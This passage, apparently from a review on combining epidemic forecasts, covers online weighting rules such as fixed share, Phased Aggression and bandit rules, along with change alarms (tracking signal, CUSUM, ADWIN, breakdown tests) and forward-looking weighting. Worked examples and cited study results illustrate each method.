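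If no switch occurs, the same settings bound the regret relative to the best single component by 12.8, compared with 7.7 for exponential weights. Allowing for two switches therefore raises the worst-case bound by about 5 over the year.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also bound the regret of fixed share over short periods. With the best settings for windows of up to $\tau$ rounds, its regret to the best component within any such window is at most $\sqrt{(\tau/2)\ln(eN\tau)}$. For four weeks and ten components the bound is 3.1, which rules out very little because the largest possible loss over four weeks is 4. A bound on a single month can't be much tighter, because a combiner that makes no assumptions has to see several scores before it can tell whether a component has become the best or was just lucky.

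The same limit applies to other methods. Adamskiy and colleagues analyse logarithmic loss, which is minus the log of the probability a forecast gave to the outcome. They calculate fixed share's exact worst-case regret over every interval and prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least as high as that of some version of fixed share. They also show that two other approaches, one of which starts a new copy of exponential weights in every round and combines the copies, are equivalent to fixed share.

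With losses of this kind, regret can be much smaller than for bounded losses in general, where the bound grows with the square root of the length of the series. Exponential weights have a regret of at most $\ln N$, however long the series. For fixed share, *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) gives a bound that grows with the number of switches times the log of $NT$.

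Fixed share has done well in recent applications outside epidemiology. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses it to combine forecasts of how many hard drives of each model will fail. With every tested share of at least one over the number of rounds, fixed share beat the best single forecaster in hindsight, by 394 to 420 units of log score for quarterly forecasts and 518 to 527 for yearly ones. Always switching to the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 units for quarterly forecasts and 408 for yearly ones. The Hub researchers had a similar experience when they chose whole ensemble methods by their recent results.

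*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies fixed share to inflation forecasts that rely on different sets of predictors. The weights also show which sources were useful and when, including forecasts that recently joined the combination.

### Guarantees against a fallback forecast

A health department may care less about matching the best component than about never doing much worse than a simple average. Equal weights have zero regret relative to the average, but they don't adjust to the components' past performance. Exponential weights do, but their regret relative to the average can grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

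Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues illustrate this in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* with two components that alternate between good and bad weeks. Component 1 has weekly losses of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while component 2 has 1, 0, 1, 0. Over a year, each has a total loss of 26, and so does the simple average. Exponential weights start equal, shift towards component 1 after its good week, and then give it too much weight in its bad week. With the best learning rate for 52 weeks, 0.33, this happens 26 times and adds 0.08 to the loss each time, or 2.1 over the year.

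This trade-off affects many rules, including exponential weights. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that if the weights on two components depend only on the difference between their total scores, the product of the regret to the best component and the regret to the average grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, so lowering one raises the other. Adding the simple average as an extra component does not avoid the problem, because keeping the regret to the average constant would require starting with nearly all the weight on it. The regret to the original components would then be very large.

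Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, avoids the trade-off by starting cautiously and taking more risk only with gains it has already made. It needs a learning rule whose regret to the best component is at most $R$, such as exponential weights, and a fallback with fixed weights, such as the simple average. In phase $k$ the combiner puts a share $2^{k-1}/R$ of the weight on the learning rule and the rest on the fallback. When the best component's lead over the fallback in that phase reaches $2R$, the learning rule restarts with twice the share, and this share never decreases.

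If $R$ is 8, slightly above the yearly bound of 7.7 for ten components, the learning rule starts with one eighth of the weight. It can lose at most 8 to the fallback, so the combination can lose at most 1. The first phase ends when the best component is 16 ahead of the fallback. The learning rule is then at least 8 ahead, and the combination has gained at least 1. The second phase can lose at most 2 and gains at least 2 if it ends. The third can lose at most 4 and gains at least 4 if it ends. The last phase puts all the weight on the learning rule and can lose at most 8, but the earlier phases have together gained at least 7. The combination is therefore never more than 1 behind the fallback, whenever the record stops.

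In general, the regret to the fallback is at most 1, and the regret to the best component is at most

$$2R(\log_2 R + 1).$$

The result requires losses within fixed limits, a valid value of $R$ and a fallback chosen in advance. The fallback can be any fixed weighting of the components, including one that puts all the weight on a component that repeats the last value, if there is one. The proof also assumes that each outcome is known before the next round, which is not true of forecasts several weeks ahead.

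The guarantee against the fallback is strong, but the guarantee against the best component is weak for short records. With $R$ at 8, the regret to the best component is at most 64, which is more than the largest possible loss over 52 weeks. The combination would also stay close to the simple average for a long time. If the best component beats the average by 0.25 a week, the first phase lasts 64 weeks.

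The guarantee also does not prevent a sudden failure from doing harm. It covers total performance since the start, so a combination that has built up a lead over the simple average can lose all of it when its most heavily weighted component fails. In the last phase of the example, the combination could lose a lead of 8 within a few weeks. A department that wants protection from the day of the failure would have to restart the count and give up what the combination has learned.

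*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that methods like Phased Aggression do not achieve the much smaller regret possible when one component is steadily better than the rest. Its algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, is designed to achieve it while keeping regret to a trusted baseline almost constant and retaining worst-case protection.

### Learning when and where to share

Fixed share gives every component the same amount of weight after every step. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) instead uses a small transformer network to set how much weight to share, which components receive it, and how fast the exponential update reacts. The network makes no forecasts itself, but after each outcome it sets these quantities for the next round from the components' recent losses. Hu trained it on past sequences to imitate the best sequence of components in hindsight.

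Directing the shared weight well also tightens the bound. Under equal sharing, the amount each switch adds to the bound includes the log of the number of components, because the shared weight spreads over all of them. For ten components, this term is 2.3. If the network has already directed half the shared weight to the component that becomes the best, the term falls to $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

In simulations with 32 components and 600 rounds, Hu compared the methods on seven kinds of changing data, measuring regret against the best sequence of components with a limited number of switches. On data where the best component switched, average regret was 25.7 for exponential weights, 19.6 for fixed share and 18.9 for the learned version. Across the seven kinds, fixed share cut the regret of exponential weights by 15 to 32 percent and the learned version cut it by only a further 1 to 5 percent, so most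 of the benefit came from fixed share.

For household electricity use, by contrast, fixed share was only about 4 percent better than exponential weights. A hand-designed rule for varying the sharing nearly halved the regret of fixed share, and the neural network reduced it by another 19 percent. But Hu ran this test once, on one dataset of 20,000 readings taken ten minutes apart. One season of weekly influenza forecasts would be too short to train such a controller unless the combiner could use data from other diseases or regions. Hu also caps large losses to keep them within the range that the theory requires, so all losses above the cap count equally.

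### Bandit weights in three COVID-19 waves

Karami and colleagues tried a related family of rules on epidemic data. They describe the rules as inspired by methods for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance playing the best one so far against trying the others. Here the slot machines are ten forecasting models, ranging from epidemic models of infection and recovery to simple trend and smoothing methods. The rules are only inspired by bandit methods because the combiner can see how all ten models would have done, while a gambler sees only the payout of the machine played.

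They tested three rules. EXP3 is a version of exponential weights that samples one model at each step and updates only that model's weight. Epsilon-greedy picks a model at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the lowest total error so far. UCB (upper confidence bound) favors models with low average errors but gives a bonus to those it has rarely picked. For epsilon-greedy and UCB, a model's weight is the share of steps in which the rule picked it. Each rule had two versions. One averaged the models' forecasts using the weights, and the other drew one model's forecast at random for each day, in proportion to the weights, across 300 noisy copies of the data.

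The data were final revised counts of daily US cases in the summer 2020, winter 2020–21 and summer 2021 waves. For each wave, the researchers fitted the models to a 10-day window and a longer window of 30 to 80 days, and forecast at two horizons of between 5 and 30 days for each window. The table shows averages over the resulting 12 settings.

| Method | Mean WIS | Root mean squared error | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
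|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, sampling | 24,439 | 42,718 | 90.8% |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 81.8% |
| Epsilon-greedy, sampling | 24,898 | 43,747 | 89.8% |
| Weights from inverse WIS | 24,915 | 40,029 | 75.8% |
| Exponential smoothing (best single model) | 25,152 | 37,794 | 52.6% |
| UCB, sampling | 25,313 | 43,720 | 86.8% |
| Simple average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76.3% |
| Last value repeated | 26,450 | 42,088 | 73.9% |

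The best bandit rule had a WIS about 4 percent lower than the simple average and 2 percent lower than plain inverse-WIS weights, but its point forecasts were worse than those of either. It beat the simple average in only 6 of the 12 settings, while the weighted-average version of EXP3 beat it in 9. In the six settings with 10-day windows, exponential smoothing had the best WIS five times and no bandit rule ever did. With the longer windows, the weighted-average version of EXP3 had the best WIS in three settings and a linear trend method had the best in the other three.

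Much of the gain in WIS probably came from wider intervals rather than better weights. The sampling version of EXP3 had intervals about 75 percent wider than the simple average's, which helped because the simple average's were too narrow. The study's sensitivity test supports this interpretation. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, epsilon-greedy picks models at random, yet its sampling version had a mean WIS of 24,642. Most of the improvement over the simple average therefore remained without any learning from the models' errors.

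The sensitivity test also shows why the units of the loss matter. Karami and colleagues varied UCB's bonus from 0.5 to 10, and the weighted-average version gave identical results at every setting because squared errors in daily cases were so large that the bonus never affected a choice.

The study is only a partial test of protection against sudden failure. The rules set weights by how well each model fitted the data in the window, not by how well it had forecast, so a model that fits the past closely can receive weight even if it forecasts badly. The weights then stayed fixed for the whole forecast, up to 30 days. The researchers chose this design because refitting the epidemic models on even shorter stretches would have given unstable results.

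## Raising an alarm when a component's errors jump

The weighting rules described so far adjust the weights a little with every new score. With an alarm, the combiner compares a component's recent errors with its usual ones, does nothing while the difference could be chance, and acts once it passes a set limit. It may then remove the component, reset the weights or ask a person to look. Stock controllers, manufacturers, economists and machine learning researchers have each developed alarms of this kind. Most of those in this section use observed errors, so they can't react until the outcome of the first bad forecast is known.

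### The tracking signal

Operations researchers devised the tracking signal for companies that forecast demand for thousands of products and can't inspect every forecast. Its input is the signed error $e_t$, the forecast minus the outcome. D. W. Trigg's version, from 1964, smooths the errors and their absolute sizes separately and divides one by the other:

$$E_t=\beta e_t+(1-\beta)E_{t-1},\qquad M_t=\beta|e_t|+(1-\beta)M_{t-1},\qquad T_t=\frac{E_t}{M_t}.$$

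When forecasts are too high as often as too low, their errors cancel in $E$ but not in $M$, so $T$ stays near 0. If every forecast is too high, $T$ approaches 1. The alarm goes off when $T$ passes a limit in either direction.

Suppose a component's errors have averaged zero with a typical size of 1, and then every forecast is 4 too high. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the signal is 0.31, 0.48 and 0.60 after the first three bad forecasts, so a limit of 0.5 raises the alarm at the third. An older version of the signal divides the plain running total of the errors by $M$. If that total is not zero and the forecasts then become very accurate, $M$ shrinks and the signal grows, so better forecasts can set off the alarm.

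The tracking signal detects bias, so it can catch a trend-following model that keeps overshooting after a peak, but it misses a component that has become erratic. If errors alternate between 4 too high and 4 too low, $T$ stays near zero even though the absolute error has quadrupled.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced for factory quality control in 1954, can track losses as well as signed errors. The combiner first standardises each new loss by subtracting the component's usual average and dividing by its usual standard deviation. It then updates a running sum:

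$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k).$$

Here $z_t$ is the standardised loss and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. A common choice is $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. In normal weeks $z$ averages zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the sum back to zero. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, each bad forecast adds 2.5:

| Bad forecasts scored | Standardised loss | S | Alarm |
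|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 5.0 | No, because S must exceed 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | Yes |

If forecasts start failing in week 0, the alarm comes in week 3 for one-week-ahead forecasts and in week 6 for four-week-ahead forecasts. A single bad week followed by ordinary ones does not raise an alarm, because the sum falls from 2.5 back to zero within about five weeks.

Statisticians describe such a chart by its average run length, which the SAS documentation defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives 465 periods between false alarms for this setting. That figure is for a two-sided chart, which also detects downward shifts. Detecting only rising losses requires just the upper half, which gives a false alarm about once in 930 periods.

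For one component with weekly forecasts, that means a false alarm once in 18 years. With 20 components whose losses vary independently, some chart gives a false alarm about every 47 weeks, or every 23 weeks if the charts are two-sided. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 reduces false alarms to about one in 950 weeks for all 20 components together. The three-standard-deviation jump then sets off the alarm at the fourth bad forecast instead of the third. The delay grows more for small shifts. A lasting increase of one standard deviation takes 10.38 forecasts on average to detect at a threshold of 5, according to the software vendor SigmaXL, and about 16 at a threshold of 8.

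The best allowance is half the shift the chart is meant to detect (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, lecture slides). An allowance of 0.5 is therefore tuned to a shift of one standard deviation, and a chart that uses it reacts slowly to large shifts. For a jump of three standard deviations, the best allowance is 1.5. With the threshold lowered to about 1.7 to keep the same false-alarm rate, the alarm comes at the second bad forecast. However, this chart would take more than 20 forecasts on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

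These false-alarm rates assume that losses are normal and independent and that their average is known. But forecast losses are skewed, and the errors of four-week-ahead forecasts issued in successive weeks overlap. The average also has to be estimated, which is the worst problem when records are short. An estimate from 12 independent scores is typically off by about 0.29 standard deviations. If it is too low by that much, ordinary weeks look slightly bad, and the interval between false alarms drops from about 930 weeks to about 110. With 20 such components, the combiner would get a false alarm every five or six weeks.

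### Measuring losses against the other components

In a surge, every component's loss rises because the numbers are larger and harder to forecast. If all 20 components' losses jump by three standard deviations, all 20 charts raise an alarm at the third forecast, so the alarms can't be used to tell which component to distrust.

A surge has a similar effect on weights based on past errors. Ulbricht's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Combined Forecasts and Forecast Breakdown Preselection*, gives the example of two models with squared errors of 4 and 1 in each of two periods. Weighting by the inverse of the total squared error gives the better model a weight of 0.8. If a break adds 40 to both models' squared errors in the next period, the better model's weight drops to 0.55, although it is still better by the same amount.

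To detect when one component fails while the others don't, the combiner can chart that component's loss relative to theirs, for example as the logarithm of its loss divided by their median loss. Subtracting the median instead can cause false alarms. If a component's loss is 60, the median is 50, and a surge triples both, the difference rises from 10 to 30 but the ratio stays at 1.2. A component that forecasts the surge correctly while the others miss it gets a lower ratio, so it doesn't set off an alarm.

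The relative loss compares components with one another, so it can't detect a failure that most of them share. The combiner also needs to monitor the ensemble's loss against that of a simple baseline.

### Break tests, breakdown tests and adaptive windows

Most tests that economists use to check whether a relationship has changed were designed for analyzing past data. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, explain that standard tests have to assume there is no break in the last 5 to 15 percent of the sample. With two years of weekly scores, these tests can't detect a break in the last 5 to 16 weeks, and an epidemic wave may be over by then. They also don't account for repeated use, so a forecaster who runs a 5 percent test every week will eventually get a false alarm. Monitoring methods, including versions of the CUSUM, set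 their limits to bound the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

A break in a model is also not the same as a failure of its forecasts. In a review, Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test the performance directly. Their input is the surprise loss, which is the loss of a forecast minus the model's average loss on the data used to fit it:

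$$SL_{t+h}=L_{t+h}-\bar L_t .$$

They average the surprise losses over $n$ forecasts and calculate

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ estimates the variability of the losses and allows for correlation between them. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5 percent level.

The test averages over the whole record, so a few recent failures have little effect on the result. Suppose 37 surprise losses average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the next three average 3. A CUSUM gives an alarm at this point, but this test's statistic is only about 1.1, because the average over all 40 is 0.225 and the three failures also increase the estimated variability. The theory requires both the fitting sample and the forecast record to be long. The test also needs the losses from fitting the model, which a health agency that receives finished forecasts doesn't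 have. The agency could use the component's earlier scores instead, but the published correction for estimation error would no longer apply.

Giacomini and Rossi show that a model's forecasts can break down even if its parameters are stable, because the variance of the random part of the outcome has increased. A surge could cause such a breakdown in every component at once. They found some evidence of a breakdown in US inflation forecasts based on unemployment, and linked it to inflation volatility and changes in monetary policy.

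Machine learning researchers work with much longer records, and they developed drift detectors for data streams in which the right model changes without notice. One of the best known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. Its input is a series of losses between 0 and 1. ADWIN keeps a window of recent losses and, after each new one, tries every way of cutting the window into an older part of $n_0$ losses and a newer part of $n_1$. It signals a change if the two averages differ by at least

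$$\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm. It then discards the older losses and goes on with a shorter window. The combiner doesn't have to choose a memory length, because the window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change.

That protection assumes little about the losses, but ADWIN is slow on weekly data. In the earlier example, component A's loss rises from 0.5 to 3. If the largest possible loss is 4, the scaled loss jumps from 0.125 to 0.75. After 40 good weeks, with $\delta$ at 0.05, ADWIN signals a change at the fifteenth bad forecast. Forecasts for many regions would supply more losses per week, but these are correlated, so treating them as independent would cause false alarms.

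### Giving predicted failures a weight of zero

Ulbricht used the breakdown test to adjust the weights. For each model, the method regresses surprise losses on earlier surprise losses and uses the result to predict the next one. If the lower 95 percent confidence limit of the prediction is above zero, the method sets the model's weight to zero and scales up the remaining weights to add to 1. Any weighting rule can be applied after the test. The prediction works only if large errors tend to follow large errors, a pattern economists call volatility clustering.

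The main test used forecasts of UK inflation from 121 models, made 1 to 12 months ahead. Breakdowns, dated in hindsight, affected about 2 percent of one-month-ahead forecasts and 17 percent of twelve-month-ahead ones. They came in clusters, so most of the failures an alarm would react to were shared across models. At one date, 94 of the 121 models broke down together at the six-month horizon.

Ulbricht compared the combinations in an unstable period around a break in UK inflation in the early 1990s and in a stable one from June 1992 to June 1999. The table gives the mean squared error of the simple average with and without the filter.

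| Horizon | Unstable period, all models | Unstable period, filtered | Stable period, all models | Stable period, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 months | 1.46 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 6 months | 3.68 | 3.40 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 12 months | 7.79 | 7.50 | 2.80 | 2.60 |

The gains are 8 percent or less, and nearly as large in the stable period as in the unstable one. The filter may therefore have helped mostly by removing persistently poor models, which ordinary trimming by past accuracy might also have done. Combinations that already weighted models by the inverse of their squared errors gained about as much at six months (from 3.67 to 3.42 in the unstable period). The median got slightly worse at twelve months in the unstable period, from 7.71 to 7.78.

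In simulations, the filter improved the simple average by 11 to 17 percent and the median by 4 to 9 percent. However, Ulbricht built volatility clustering, the pattern the filter needs, into the simulated errors. On other UK series, the filter improved many forecasts of interest rates and unemployment but hardly changed those of industrial production. Ulbricht concludes that the filter never caused a statistically significant loss, but the results chapter includes a few weakly significant losses, mainly for combinations that weight models by rank.

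### Excluding faulty sensors from a biomass estimate

Siegl, Brunner and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble‐based adaptive soft sensor for fault‐tolerant biomass monitoring*, tested automatic exclusion on simulated and real sensor faults. Weighing dried samples takes days, so they used three sub-models to estimate the amount of yeast in a 15-litre tank every 30 seconds. One used the quantity of base added to control acidity, one the carbon dioxide in the exhaust gas, and one an infrared spectrum of the liquid.

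At each step, the algorithm fits a line to the ensemble's last ten estimates and extends it to the present. It then uses a t-test to check whether the gap between each sub-model and that value is too large to be due to chance, given the sub-model's recent noise. A sub-model that differs at the 5 percent level gets no weight for that step. Each remaining sub-model gets less weight the further its noise rises above its usual level. If the test excludes all three sub-models, the algorithm uses the value from the extended line as its estimate.

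The table shows the root mean squared error in grams per litre during each fault. The first four faults were simulated and the last two were real.

| Fault | Base | Carbon dioxide | Infrared | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base readings lost | 4.41 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Noise in infrared signal | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Lasting shift in carbon dioxide | 1.65 | 4.68 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| All three together | 2.25 | 2.72 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
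| Infrared wrongly calibrated | 1.32 | 1.94 | 28.75 | 1.14 |
| Base readings lost, infrared not cooled | 1.35 | 0.79 | 7.69 | 0.70 |

The ensemble's error was never close to that of the worst sub-model, and it was lower than that of the best one in three of the six cases. Excluding a sub-model entirely was most clearly useful for the wrongly calibrated infrared sensor, because even a weight of 0.1 on it would have added several grams to the ensemble's error. But Siegl and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with a plain median of the three sub-models, which also resists a single bad one, so although exclusion worked, it is unclear whether it worked better than this much simpler method.

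This kind of test can readmit a sub-model that is still faulty. During the last fault, the base sub-model's estimate rose until it crossed the ensemble's, and the t-test readmitted the sub-model because the two estimates agreed. The noise-based weights reduced its influence shortly afterward.

The test also compares models with the ensemble's recent path instead of a measured outcome, a weakness that matters more for forecasting than for yeast. Yeast in a tank grows smoothly, so a sudden departure from that path usually means a faulty sensor. In an epidemic, the test would exclude a model that correctly forecast a peak, because its forecast departed from the path, and keep the models that continued the trend. Comparing models with observed outcomes is safer, but the combiner then has to wait for scores.

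### An alarm or gradual down-weighting

Eklund and colleagues compared an alarm with continuous forgetting, but they applied both to the data used to fit a single model, not to the weights of a combination. They simulated series whose level shifted once, at period 110, and forecast one step ahead from period 100 to 150. Starting five periods after a CUSUM alarm, the alarm method moved weight over 20 periods from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the alarm. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to a model that always used the full history.

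| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 1.2 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm, then switch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Last 20 observations only | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Average over all window lengths | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Fast exponential forgetting | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

When nothing changed, the alarm did not make forecasts less accurate, while fast forgetting made them much less accurate. After large shifts, forgetting improved accuracy far more than the alarm did. Eklund and colleagues therefore prefer the continuous methods, especially averaging over window lengths. The alarm did poorly partly because it responds slowly. Only 40 periods remained after the shift, so the new model could take over completely for at most about the last 15. In a second version, which spread the switch over 60 periods, it never took over completely.

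The result is similar for weights in the earlier three-component example. After A fails, its one-week-ahead forecasts are 100 too high, while those of B and C are 10 too high. With the Hub's rule and a 12-week window, A adds a total of about 203 to the weighted mean's error over the following weeks. Removing A at the third bad forecast, when the CUSUM alarm sounds, lowers that total only to 163, because most of the added error comes before the alarm. A four-week window without any alarm lowers it to about 94, but that window also reduces A's weight after one unlucky week, which would not set off the alarm.

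An alarm makes most sense when failures are rare, large and lasting, and the weights should otherwise reflect a long history of errors. It also removes a failed component's influence completely, which gradual methods may not do. For example, with ten components and fixed share at 5 percent, each component always keeps at least 0.5 percent of the weight, so one that forecasts 100 times the true number adds about half the true number to a weighted mean. A weighted median would limit that error without an alarm.

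The harm from a false alarm depends on which component it removes. If five equally accurate components have errors with a correlation of 0.5, wrongly dropping one raises the error variance of the simple average by about 4 percent. With 20 components the increase is about 0.3 percent, so a combination of many similar components can use a sensitive alarm. Wrongly dropping the one component that is much better than the rest raises the error variance far more.

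Alarms work worst when components fail and recover repeatedly, as many of the Hub's case models did. An alarm based on four-week-ahead scores would have removed Karlen-pypm weeks after the Delta peak, too late to protect the ensemble, and slow reinstatement would have kept it out at the start of the next wave.

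## Setting weights before the outcome is known

Fast weights, fixed share and alarms can respond to a failure only after the outcome of the first bad forecast is known. But when the weights are set, a combiner already has the latest data, the new forecasts and a record of how each component performed the last time the data looked similar. Methods that use this information can adjust the weights before the first bad forecast is scored.

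These safeguards can also act against the wrong component, so it is useful to test them on two hard cases. Suppose a region had 100 admissions this week, and four of the five components forecast 100, 105, 110 and 115 weekly admissions four weeks from now. In the first case, a bug multiplies the fifth component's output by ten, so it forecasts 1,000, but only about 108 patients are admitted. In the second case, the fifth component is the only one to project growth of 40 percent a week. It forecasts 384, and 384 patients are admitted.

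### Weights that depend on conditions

For components with a record over several epidemic waves, Ray and colleagues think the most promising approach is to let the weights depend on covariates, meaning measured conditions such as the recent trend in cases. One way to write such a weight is

$$w_m(x)=\frac{\exp(a_m+b_m x)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j+b_j x)},$$

where $x$ is the covariate, $a_m$ reflects how good component $m$ is in general, and $b_m$ determines how its weight changes with conditions. If every $b_m$ is zero, the weights are the same in all conditions.

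Take a trend-following model and a flat model that repeats the last value, and let $x$ be this week's growth rate minus last week's. Suppose past waves gave $a=1$ and $b=10$ for the trend-follower and zero for both in the flat model. While growth is steady, the trend-follower's weight is 0.73. If growth slows from 40 to 20 percent a week, $x$ is −0.2 and the weight immediately drops to 0.27. With admissions at 1,000, the trend-follower now forecasts 2,074 for four weeks ahead and the flat model 1,000. If admissions then level off, the weighted mean is 289 too high, compared with 785 under the old weight. However, if the slowdown was a holiday reporting gap and growth continues at 20 percent, the weighted mean is 785 too low, compared with 289 under the old weight. The rule also doesn't help if admissions peak without slowing first.

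The rule only requires that the same conditions favour the same models each time. The best weights don't have to persist from week to week, and for COVID-19 cases they rarely did. Karlen-pypm tended to catch upswings and overshoot near peaks, so such a rule could use it well.

Learning that pattern takes several surges. With ten components and one covariate, the rule has 18 free parameters to estimate, compared with one for the Hub's rule. A single wave has one peak, and a quirk of that peak could be mistaken for a general pattern. Adding data from many states helps only to a limited extent, because most state peaks belong to the same few national waves. Ray and colleagues note that earlier influenza work with similar weights had many years of training data. COVID-19 components also joined and left the ensemble, and if a team has rewritten its model since the last wave, the model's earlier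 forecasts are of little use for setting its weight.

A combiner can also use regime-switching weights, which means keeping a separate set of weights for each phase, such as growth and peak, and averaging the sets by the current probability of each phase. If the trend-follower's weight is 0.8 in growth and 0.2 around a peak, a 30 percent chance of a peak gives it a weight of 0.62. That probability is hard to estimate, since estimating it well requires most of the information needed for a good forecast.

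Neither version checks the new forecast, so neither can detect a bug. Suppose the fifth component has a weight of 0.5 because it predicted earlier rises. If it correctly forecasts 384, the weighted mean is 246, which is closer to the outcome than the simple average of 163. If it wrongly forecasts 1,000, the weighted mean is 554.

### Weights from predicted errors

A combiner can also weight each component by its predicted next loss. In an arbitrated ensemble, a second model for each component learns from past conditions and the component's losses under them, then predicts its loss under today's conditions. The combiner uses this prediction instead of the average past loss in a rule such as the Hub's exponential one.

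In the earlier three-component example, A had an average loss of 0.5 and the others 1.0, which gave A a weight of 0.79. Suppose A's losses have tended to rise by 0.5 for every 10-point slowdown in growth. After a 20-point slowdown, its predicted loss is 1.5, and its weight drops to 0.06 before any bad forecast has been scored. The latest four-week-ahead loss available for training is still four weeks old, but the method predicts losses from current conditions. It can therefore reduce a model's weight ahead of a kind of failure that appears in the training data, but not ahead of a new kind.

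Ulbricht's breakdown filter is a crude version of this, setting a model's weight to zero when its predicted loss is high enough. Gibbs and Vasnev (2024) go further and choose the weights that minimise the expected loss given the predicted errors, according to *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025).

The results in the two hard cases depend largely on the second model's inputs. If it uses only the growth rate, it treats the faulty and the correct forecast alike. If it also uses each forecast's distance from the others, it learns how lone high forecasts have done on average. Most of them were wrong, so it would predict a large loss for the correct one too.

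### Forward-looking Bayesian weights

Luo and colleagues feed information from the current forecasts into weights that change over time. Each component has a hidden score $u$, and its weight is proportional to $e^{u}$. The score evolves as

$$u_{m,t}=c_0+c_1u_{m,t-1}+c_2 d_{m,t}+\varepsilon_{m,t},$$

where $d_{m,t}$ is the component's diversity, a measure of how far its forecast is from the others:

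$$d_{m}=\frac{\sum_i (q_m-q_i)^2}{\sum_{i,j}(q_i-q_j)^2}.$$

The coefficients also change over time. The method estimates all of this by simulating 1,000 possible paths for the scores and favouring those whose weights would have forecast the outcomes well. Replacing diversity with a covariate such as recent growth would make the weights depend on current conditions.

The main test combined five models of the monthly real price of oil from 1992 to August 2024, a period with several crashes. The table gives the root mean squared error of the combinations and of a forecast that repeats the last price.

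| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last price repeated | 2.33 | 4.53 | 6.57 |
| Equal weights | 2.24 | 4.37 | 6.41 |
| Bayesian averaging, 24-month window | 2.15 | 4.22 | 6.27 |
| Changing weights, no diversity term | 1.51 | 3.40 | 5.22 |
| Changing weights with diversity term | 1.34 | 3.03 | 4.68 |

The diversity term lowered the error by 10 to 11 percent and the continuous ranked probability score by 15 to 18 percent. The changing weights themselves brought a much larger gain. One month ahead, their error was a third lower than that of the best single model, while equal weights only matched that model. This gain may be overstated, because in the published algorithm the step that favours paths fitting the outcome of period $t$ comes before the forecast for period $t$. If the computations followed that order, the weights already reflected the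 outcome they were meant to forecast, and the results with and without the diversity term both look better than they would have been in real use.

The method did less well when prices collapsed between June 2008 and January 2009. Its errors rose relative to those of a forecast that repeats the last price, slightly at one month ahead and more at three and six. Two of the five models, one based on raw-material prices and one a vector autoregression (which forecasts several series jointly from their past values), became much more accurate one month ahead, which made the equally weighted combination more accurate too. The method with the diversity term still had the lowest relative error of all the combinations, and its 95 percent intervals contained the actual price throughout.

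The weights did adapt over longer periods. The vector autoregression, which forecast best in volatile times, had a high weight in 2003–2008 and a much lower one in the calm years 2009–2014.

On quarterly US data, the diversity term lowered the squared-error measure from 0.252 to 0.227 for inflation, but only from 0.628 to 0.619 for GDP growth. For the probability forecasts of GDP growth, it improved the logarithmic score from 0.794 to 0.772 but slightly worsened the continuous ranked probability score. Luo and colleagues suggest that the ranked probability score worsened because they had tuned the starting coefficients on inflation.

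Diversity raises the weight of any outlier, including a faulty one. Luo and colleagues recognise that relying on diversity alone would overvalue poor models that merely differ from good ones. The effect in a single step is small, however, because $d$ cannot exceed one half. With five components that start equal and $c_2$ at its maximum of 1, a distant outlier's weight rises from 0.20 to about 0.27, whether it forecasts 384 or 1,000.

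### Screening out extreme forecasts

The opposite approach is to distrust outliers. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts gives 110 in both hard cases, which is nearly perfect in the first and 274 too low in the second. A size limit separates the cases only by luck. Rejecting anything above five times the median forecast removes the 1,000 and keeps the 384, but if admissions doubled every week, the same limit would remove the correct forecast of 1,600. Ray and colleagues call screening a difficult task for this reason.

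Shorter horizons make it easier to tell the bug from a real surge. An output multiplied by ten is ten times too high at every horizon, so the faulty component also forecasts about 1,000 for next week, although the latest count is only 100. The component projecting growth forecasts 140 for next week, and one projecting weekly doubling would forecast 200. A check that flags any one-week-ahead forecast more than three times the latest count would catch the bug without flagging either surge.

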